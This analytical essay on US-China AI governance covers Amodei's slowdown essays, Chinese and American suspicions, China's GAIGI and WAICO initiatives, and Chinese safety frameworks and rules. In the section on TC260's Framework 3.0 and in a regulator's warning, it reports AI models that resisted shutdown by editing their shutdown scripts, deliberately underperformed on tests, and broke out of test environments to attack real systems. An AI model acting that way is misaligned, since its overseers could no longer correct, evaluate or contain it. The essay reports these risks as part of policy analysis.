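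Suspicion of Anthropic in China also comes from outside the state. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a personal post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which spread widely that September. Liu asked readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever, and said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply that intelligence openly and cheaply to everyone. Like many Americans, he feared that a few companies would hold most of the world's resources.

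Liu also explained why he kept building systems that he expected to make his skills obsolete. If he stopped, he wrote, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. American executives have defended their haste with much the same argument, and Liu's post suggests that people in Chinese laboratories also feel caught in the race.

### The second essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, after Washington and Beijing had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which he welcomed in a footnote. The essay restates his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He now presents the two as parts of a single policy, which he had not done in his one-sentence outline in September.

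Most of the essay by Anthropic's head concerns American law, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out the rules he wants Congress to pass. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build the next one, and the authorities could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its capabilities.

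In his second essay, Amodei again called for blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted to cut off China's remote access to data centres, guard model weights and algorithmic secrets more closely, and act more forcefully against distillation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the three bills Amodei backed for this purpose as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Chinese officials do not seem to have answered this essay as they answered the first.

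Amodei argues that stricter export controls would help the United States keep its lead, and that a secure lead would give American companies room to slow down and work more carefully. A laboratory can spend three months testing a model without losing its place only if its competitors are far behind.

This is a coherent safety argument, and it confirms much of what Beijing suspects. By Amodei's account, American caution depends on China staying behind, so his case for holding Chinese companies back grows stronger as they catch up, whether or not they have done anything reckless. A Chinese developer could adopt every safety practice in the essay and still be subject to the controls, because they apply to Chinese companies regardless of how they behave.

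The second essay weakens one common Chinese claim. In September Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the Global Times that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to slow while it kept going. By the end of November Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. It also planned to try a waiting period of its own, though at 14 days this was far shorter than the one proposed for the law. These steps are modest, and a sceptic may say that a six-week delay does a leading company little harm, but they are still evidence against Ma's prediction that no company would slow down.

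thezvi, who supports most of the proposals, finds a gap in them. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does not say whether he would want one if every country joined. An answer would interest Chinese readers a good deal. If he would accept a universal pause, then his objection is to falling behind while others carry on, and China could in principle remove it by agreeing to stop as well. If he would refuse even then, a Chinese offer of restraint would not be enough to satisfy him.

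### Where the reading runs into trouble

Trump's rejection of the slowdown is hard to reconcile with the Chinese account of American policy. His chip policy was also looser than the one Amodei wanted. NDTV notes that he kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that Beijing avoided buying in order to develop its own industry. His administration had also so far held off on tougher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia and on sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distillation. If talk of AI safety were Washington's cover for containing China, one would expect the president to use it.

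Shortly before Qi's article appeared in the Global Times, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China. The experts Qi quotes conclude that "slow down" and "no moratorium" are both meant to contain China and preserve American hegemony.

This view is partly right. Amodei and Trump agree that China should not catch up, as NDTV also observes. That shared aim explains the chip controls, but not why one of them wants American laboratories to slow down and the other calls the idea a conspiracy. If a call to slow American AI and a refusal to slow it both count as proof of containment, no American position on the pace of AI could count against the theory.

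Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the American technology industry used the story of a race with China to press for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The push for lighter regulation goes against Beijing's reading. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety rules. In American politics, the rivalry with China has been at least as useful to opponents of safety rules as to supporters.

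The idea that Amodei's essay hides its purpose is also hard to sustain. Anthropic had been openly asking for chip controls and a democratic lead since at least the Paris summit, well before the request to slow down. Amodei had already argued for restricting China in the Senate and on his company's website, so he did not need to hide the idea in a safety essay. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that as recently as January 2026 he held that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. The new request also worked against the old one, since slowing American laboratories would by itself narrow the lead he wanted to protect.

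One could reply that what changed in 2026 was the competition. Chinese models had improved quickly, and Ma's view was that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. That would explain the timing about as well as Amodei's own explanation does. It is worse at explaining rules that would bind American companies by law and leave Chinese companies free to keep going. Congress cannot order a Chinese company to wait 90 days before using a new model.

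Amodei also has reasons for wanting a lead that are not merely commercial. Anthropic's May 2026 paper says that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power among nations. Anyone who believes this will care a great deal which government has such AI first. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, and it is a real dilemma for anyone who takes seriously both the danger of moving too fast and the danger of falling behind.

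The American debate teacher Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. This last question raises the security dilemma again, and pointing to the Chinese government's vices does not answer it.

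Western defenders of the essay therefore tend to overestimate how much its sincerity matters to Beijing. A Chinese official who believed all of it would have reason to talk to Amodei, but also to get more chips.

Some Chinese state bodies accept both that AI is dangerous and that talks are needed. According to Tom's Hardware, China's standards administration, working with the country's internet regulator, has said that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control. China Daily accused the three executives of plotting against China, but went on to say that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes the risks harder to manage. It argued that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it supported the dialogue their governments were about to hold.

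## The view from Washington that China's proposals are meant to slow America and write the rules

American officials who distrust China's AI proposals think Beijing wants international rules that would loosen American chip controls and spread Chinese standards. Many of them also think that anything that slows American developers helps China, an argument they have used mostly against other Americans. China's own texts give some support to the worry about chips and standards, but very little to the idea that Beijing is trying to slow American labs.

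### What American officials object to

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance argued that excessive regulation would most harm countries already leading in AI, such as the United States, and could paralyse the technology's development. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, took the speech as a sign that the Trump administration might move away from multilateral governance.

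Vance's argument holds even if China has no bad intentions. A rule that delays only the most capable models for testing slows whoever has them and gives everyone else time to catch up. Chinese commentators make the opposite complaint, that rules would keep the leader ahead, and each side is right about some rules.

Later statements mention China directly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation, or had been "influenced by Chinese companies attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) quotes the passage and reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the White House "highly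 skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Helberg saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity threats and deepfakes, but said the administration had not yet decided how to do so.

The administration does want the world to adopt common standards, provided they are American. Basu reports that at the New Delhi AI summit in early 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from the chips up. In Beijing that May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington would use American best practices and values to set the course for AI and then spread them to the world, according to *Bessentas*, a Lithuanian report from Diena.lt. Chinese officials could quote both men when they accuse Washington of wanting to write the rules.

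An American sceptic can still argue that it matters who writes the rules, because China does not always honour what it signs. Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, points out that in 2021 China joined a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would have banned some of China's own practices. American companies work under a free press and independent courts, so they would probably find it harder to ignore a promise their government had made. The same agreement could therefore restrain the United States more than China.

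### GAIGI clause by clause

GAIGI creates no obligations and contains no numerical limits, inspections or deadlines. A suspicious reader therefore looks at what China could demand later if other governments accepted the initiative's principles.

China asks that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI. The stated purpose is fairness more than safety. An American reader would notice the words "social system", because Amodei's case for keeping advanced chips from China rests partly on the Chinese form of government. A country that accepted this clause could no longer use that reason.

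The same paragraph of the text from the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney opposes disruption of the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", again with the aim of letting every country develop AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees this as an attempt to delegitimise American restrictions on advanced semiconductors. If enough governments endorsed the clause, Washington would appear to break an international norm each time it refused an export licence.

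The clause would also restrain Beijing if governments applied it evenly. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* notes that China has used its dominance in critical minerals as leverage in its trade dispute with the United States. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said in 2026 that China's "grip on rare earth control" would deny the United States any chance of using AI for evil. Gao cannot commit his government, but an American negotiator could fairly ask whether "coercive measures" include restrictions on rare earths.

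China also wants AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". GAIGI gives no safety reason for this, although supporters of open models argue that they are safer because many people can examine them for faults. A suspicious American sees a threat to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a think tank in Bratislava, economist Alicia García Herrero of the bank Natixis argues that China aims to make open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) the global default. This would erode American companies' market share and the prices they can charge. The clause is also hard to reconcile with China's call, a paragraph earlier, to keep terrorists from misusing AI, because a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them.

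Beijing's support for openness has limits. When GAIGI appeared, the editors who published Huang's article remarked that China's internet regulator had recently banned Hugging Face. In 2026 Chinese agencies reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A suspicious American would say that China supports openness only while it is catching up. But security is also one reason American companies keep their models closed, so a Chinese restriction might equally mean that Beijing has begun to share their security concerns.

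On sovereignty, China uses GAIGI to ask those who supply AI to other countries to "strictly abide by their laws". This protects countries from foreign manipulation, but it also means that an American company selling a chatbot in a country that forbids criticism of the government should make the chatbot comply with the ban. Huang expected sovereignty to become a core tenet of China's AI diplomacy, and he seems to have been right. In July 2026 China gave the UN a position paper on cyber governance organised around "digital sovereignty", according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

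The clause on testing has the clearest safety purpose. China proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for riskier systems, and asks developers to build AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Huang finds this consistent with American, British and European proposals. The clause's main gap is that it doesn't say who would do the testing or what would count as a risk. Chatham House argues that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the internet regulator, which could turn a safety test into a political one. This is a reasonable worry about how China might apply the clause, but an American safety researcher could accept the wording.

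Finally, China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an institution to govern AI, and wants developing countries to have a greater say. The stated purpose is to coordinate work on major issues, including security. Huang notes that developing nations hold the power at the UN, unlike in the G7 or the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. Basu goes further, saying Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN.

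More votes would give China influence over definitions and over what other governments come to regard as normal, which is valuable but slow to take effect. They would not let China give orders to American companies, because General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding and the United States has a veto in the Security Council.

GAIGI does not propose that countries pause, train smaller models or accept a limit on computing power. Its demands for explainable and controllable AI could slow developers if a treaty made them binding, but they would slow Chinese developers too. Americans have most reason to distrust the clauses that would help China develop AI faster.

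### From the Action Plan to WAICO

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 deals with more practical matters than GAIGI. It covers safety, sustainable development, data standards, and infrastructure such as data centres and networks. According to Basu, China called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI in the plan.

A year later China founded WAICO, an organisation outside the UN system, according to a summary from Caixin Global. The founding agreement places its headquarters in Shanghai and describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). A suspicious American will conclude that Beijing wants the UN's legitimacy without its supervision. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended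 the signing, so he at least did not treat WAICO as a hostile rival.

The ministry says WAICO's aims under the agreement are to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", which could cover almost anything. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, is more specific. It lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. It includes safe and trustworthy AI among the objectives but does not list safety testing as a function.

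When China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, the Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports. Americans who say that China wants to write standards are therefore repeating what a Chinese official announced, but they still have to show that the standards would be bad or would unfairly favour Chinese companies.

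The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Chatham House describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, a loose term for developing and non-Western countries that fits Russia and Serbia poorly. The United States and its main allies did not join. Many of those allies belong to Pax Silica, a group Washington launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both.

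WAICO had 38 members within about a month of its founding. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In May, Basu had written that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, which is no longer true. He also thought these countries were unlikely to adopt China's state-centred view of technology wholesale, because many of them also see value in liberal norms and want to deal with several powers. That judgement may hold up better, since a government can join WAICO to get training for its engineers and still keep its own views on censorship.

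### What analysts think WAICO is for

Chatham House reads WAICO as part of a bid to set the rules, and argues that the bid would win little support without good Chinese models. Just before the conference where WAICO was launched, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model that costs much less to run than its leading American rivals. Countries that depend on such models have a reason to listen when China proposes rules for AI.

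Basu, writing for Carnegie before WAICO was founded, expected China to use it to agree on positions with friendly governments and then take those positions to the UN. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 describes a similar process. He thinks WAICO can matter without replacing any existing body, because officials who train and technicians who draft standards there may come to see Chinese practices as normal and then promote them in more influential organisations.

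Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, suggests that treating WAICO as a body for setting norms may be "the wrong starting point". She thinks it mostly brings together AI projects China was already running with individual countries. Xi's concrete promises support her view so far. He offered 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread mainly through the use of Chinese models and infrastructure, and less through any document WAICO adopts.

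None of these analysts describes WAICO as mainly a safety body, though Blablová sees some potential for it to become one. She cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones, and says that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged better testing.

The development and standards readings are compatible. An official who spends a month in Shanghai learning to use Chinese models gets useful training and also learns Chinese methods of evaluating them. Analysts disagree about how much influence will follow. WAICO is too new to settle that, but China's record in older standards organisations gives some guidance. The Lowy Institute wrote in 2024 that China had taken a larger part in international bodies that set technical standards for AI, but did not dominate them. It found "limited evidence" that Beijing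 had bent standards to serve its own interests, and thought China might be better placed to block democratic standards than to impose its own. This makes the complaint in the American AI Action Plan look overstated, though Lowy was writing before WAICO existed.

### The charge that slowing down at home helps China

The argument about China became most heated in September 2026, when Americans were asking for the slowdown. On 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters asked Trump about it. He said "We're leading China in AI" and "whoever wins AI, wins", and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day, alongside his post about a conspiracy that pleased only China, he claimed that people were reacting against AI and data centres only because America led every other country. He added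 "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*.

Trump claimed that China would benefit from the campaign, not that China had organised it. He gave no evidence that anyone in Beijing was happy, and the Global Times had denounced Amodei's essay the day before. China might still gain from an American slowdown even while its newspapers complained about Amodei for suggesting it. Amodei had tried to prevent such a gain by asking Washington to keep its chip controls.

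Speaker Johnson made the same case more calmly. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN on 13 September. He said America would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. He was less opposed to regulation in an NBC interview the same day, when he asked for strict rules to keep AI from getting out of control as long as they did not stifle innovation, according to Infobae's *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó que frenar* (2026).

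Johnson also told CNN "that's fine" if frontier companies wanted to slow down, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question as Industry Calls*. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected they were partly worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

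This is hard to reconcile with the argument about China. If OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily spent six months on safety work, China would gain as much time as it would from a six-month delay ordered by Congress. A defender of Johnson could reply that a company can speed up again the day after a Chinese breakthrough, while Congress might take months to repeal a law. That is a good reason to prefer voluntary restraint, or to write a law with an escape clause. But anyone who makes that reply accepts that American developers can sometimes slow down without losing to China, and that part of the objection is to regulation itself.

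In September 2026 Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He also said that American military defences would not matter if China pulled ahead, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. In terms of Jervis's Stag Hunt, Bessent thinks that China is very unlikely to slow down and that slowing down alone would be a disaster. Anyone who believes both should not slow down. A Chinese official who has just heard Trump dismiss guardrails can reason the same way.

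Bessent thinks the United States can safely hold some talks with China. In May he told CNBC that the two countries could discuss AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that the talks would be the same if China were far ahead (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China because it is*, 2026). By November he expected the two governments to exchange methods of testing models, but warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His view resembles Amodei's belief that a secure lead gives the leader room to be careful. But if a country can safely discuss limits only when it is ahead, China has good reason to put off serious limits until it has caught up.

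### Why other countries might want what China offers

China's complaints about American chip controls show that the controls hurt, but they do not help an American decide whether China wants security or dominance. Any government under such controls would ask for relief, whatever it meant to do with the chips. In November 2022, a month after the first American controls on advanced chips, China's Foreign Ministry submitted a paper on AI ethics in Geneva that denounced the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", as Huang recounts. In July 2023 the Chinese ambassador to the UN complained of "exclusive small clubs". China's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated both complaints that October.

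Developing countries also have their own reasons to like China's clauses. At the launch of WAICO, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power. Guterres asked for affordable computing and more training, praised China's open-source models, and called for mutually recognised standards for model testing. Guests at a Chinese ceremony will be polite to their host, but countries without their own chip industries already know that computing power is scarce.

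Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, argues that American policy has made China's offer more attractive. The Trump administration abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, and later reversed the order. A country that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to worry about losing access that way. Zweifel-Keegan doubts that such a country would gain as much independence as China promises, since it would still be building its economy around Chinese technology.

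A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, is the clearest sign of how Washington sees WAICO. In the draft, addressed to 35 countries and regions that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June, the department warned that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not mention China or WAICO, and officials had not sent it when the reports appeared. The State Department declined to comment, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

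In return, Washington is offering these countries cooperation on research, computing infrastructure and energy under the June statement, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, and Pax Silica gives its members access to shared investment opportunities. Washington does not offer a global forum for setting rules. It has also cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and left the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, two groups that dealt with digital rights and cybersecurity training. Basu thinks this retreat gives Beijing an opening. The administration wants to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, which will be harder to do from outside them.

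The administration could answer that joining a body gives that body authority, and that American products can spread American standards without a treaty. Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread in much the same way. The plan works only if other countries choose American products, and the early signs are mixed. Seventy-eight companies applied to the Commerce Department's programme to promote AI exports, but Politico reported that many of the biggest AI companies doubted it would increase their foreign sales much. Among models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen family had passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web, compared with 418 million during 2026 for Google's Gemma. Chatham House puts Qwen's total at nearly one billion, which would still be more than twice Gemma's.

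Kazakhstan shows what a smaller country would lose if it were made to choose between the United States and China. The United States welcomed it into Pax Silica in June 2026, citing its large reserves of critical minerals. In July it became a founding member of WAICO, and its president offered to host the organisation's regional office for Central Asia.

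## The view that the safety concern is real, even where advantage is also sought

Officials in Beijing and Washington can seek advantage from a safety proposal and still believe in the danger it addresses. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ over how to frame and rank them (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). If he is right, the worry in each country is largely sincere.

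A more guarded view is that motives are mixed. According to Singer and colleagues, the leading experts in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appear genuinely worried about catastrophe, but the government probably backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

Speeches at summits are poor evidence for either view, because a government that cared only about advantage would make them too. A government's conduct at home is better evidence, because domestic rules slow down its own companies and raise their costs, and a technical guide for regulators earns it little goodwill abroad.

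### Chinese warnings to foreign and domestic audiences

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) is a short collection of Chinese statements. In one, from that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. In another, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also warned the Council that AI could cause human extinction.

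MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for willing partners. It chose statements by Chinese figures "demonstrating their desire to coordinate" and included none that suggest otherwise. The collection shows that powerful people in China have made such statements, but not how often they make them or what they do when safety and growth conflict. It also lists professors' statements alongside the president's. Most of the speakers were addressing foreigners, at Davos, at the UN or on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders.

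Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the scholars in the collection, argued in April 2025 that the two countries should rebuild trust to deal with "the existential risks of AI". That argument is compatible with Xiao's later complaint about Anthropic's commercial motives.

Chinese scientists have also given warnings that few foreigners were likely to hear. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three of them, mostly through Chinese-language speeches and articles that nobody promoted abroad. These would have been a poor way to fool foreigners. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua told a Chinese conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it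 was still rudimentary.

The same essay gives reasons for caution. Chinese experts rarely contradict party policy in public, and some may talk about AI risk because it makes them look farsighted. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells safeguards for AI. Huang has called for as much investment in managing risks as in development, but his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, the third scientist, has a better record. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

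Experts may also be much more concerned about AI safety than politicians are. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation close to China's internet regulator, that focused much more on frontier risks than the organisation's earlier publications had. But the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

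### What the Chinese government tells its own regulators

The AI Safety Governance Framework has more official weight than any scientist's speech. The standards committee TC260 has issued a version each September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In the first version, the committee did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control.

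In September 2025, TC260's Framework 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Its countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The committee also wants humans to keep the final decision at critical stages.

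In Framework 2.0, TC260 uses the phrase "loss of control" for more than rogue AI. It also warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, by which it means that terrorists might obtain the knowledge from an AI system. It recommends that developers keep such sensitive material out of their training data.

The committee warned about the risks of open-source models, an awkward subject for Chinese industry, whose leading companies give many of their models away. It said that criminals could use these models to train malicious ones and that a flaw in a base model could spread to everything built on it. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They find the remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to a request for better assessment of how flaws spread. Still, a government interested only in promoting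 open models to the world would have had little reason to bring the subject up.

Sheehan and Singer think China's AI Safety Governance Framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. But foreigners were always part of the audience too. The committee issued an official English translation, and a Chinese professor, Hong, told China Daily that the framework offered "a China solution to global AI governance". Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the earlier versions as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The day after version 3.0 appeared, Guo Jiakun cited it to foreign reporters, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

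The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), contains the most specific warnings. It describes models that refused to stop when told to and altered or disabled their shutdown script, others that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, and some that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. It also concedes that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy.

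TC260 lists models that refuse to shut down among the risks inherent in AI. Two pages later, it adds the risk that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points to this clause and to an appendix in which the committee includes respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to take sides in what makes AI trustworthy.

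The complaint about chips takes up one sentence and the technical hazards many pages, which suggests that the talk of rogue models is not there to lend weight to the complaint. Officials seem to have had mixed motives, listing everything about AI that worried them, including American policy. The committee also openly calls promoting innovation the first task, even as it asks for equal attention to development and safety.

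### What is binding in China

None of the three frameworks is binding, but Chinese officials can turn guidance into standards quickly. Within four months of the release of version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks, which the framework sorts into five levels from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

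| Chinese measure | Force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Binding | Mostly politically sensitive content |
| Safety standard for generative AI, November 2025 | Applied through compulsory filing | 31 risks, with political ones first |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Review of AI projects by ethics committees |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Sets requirements for developers | Includes "operational loss of control" |
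| Standard for AI agent safety | Will be mandatory, still in draft in September 2026 | Safety of AI agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Nearly all the dangers, including loss of control |
| Company safety commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary | Testing and frontier risks |

Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the ethics measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up the committees. China also made a modest addition to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, an article on AI that mostly commits the state to supporting research and improving oversight, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

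China's regulators can make companies wait. In 2023 Chinese developers held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI, and several major products came out once the rules were in force. The delay hurt Chinese companies when ChatGPT was already popular elsewhere. But the rules dealt mainly with what chatbots might say about politics.

The agent rules come closer to the dangers that worry Amodei. Under the policy of May 2026, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Tse told Reuters that the mandatory standard for agent safety would be the first of its kind in the world. If regulators finish the standard and delay a profitable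 Chinese product because of it, that will be much stronger evidence of concern than any of the frameworks.

### An institute without powers and promises without penalties

CnAISDA brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about AI.

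The association cannot order companies to do anything and does not test models itself. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Singer and his co-authors based on their longer paper, reported in 2025 that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It explains itself only in English, so it is evidently meant for foreigners. Several of its members do test models, however, for problems ranging from harming China's national image to helping someone make a dangerous chemical.

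In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments much like those that developers from around the world had made at the Seoul summit. A slightly expanded version followed in July 2025, without DeepSeek among the signatories. By then, none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled its commitments there. AI Frontiers adds that, although the Chinese record was worse than average, compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

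Safety work appeared to increase in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. In May, one of its headlines reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while "Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". An ordinary explanation is that a company gets into trouble when a customer misuses its model, whereas loss of control still seems remote to most customers and regulators.

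### Whether American practice matches American diplomacy

Under Biden, American diplomats at Bletchley supported government testing of new models, and the United States then convened the network of safety institutes. At home, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, while the American institute tested models by agreement with the companies. The administration's diplomacy roughly matched its domestic practice, although it asked for more testing than it could compel.

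Trump ended the match when he revoked Biden's order, which left American companies without even the reporting duty. His administration kept the safety institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His own order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete", and finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. American laboratories have chosen to delay some work, but no federal testing rule required it.

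In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts ask why the United States keeps presenting itself as the leader of the AI safety conversation when it has no basic federal framework for regulating AI. Others argue that a government truly worried about frontier AI would start by strengthening its rules at home. That is a reasonable test, and Chinese officials should expect Americans to apply it to China too.

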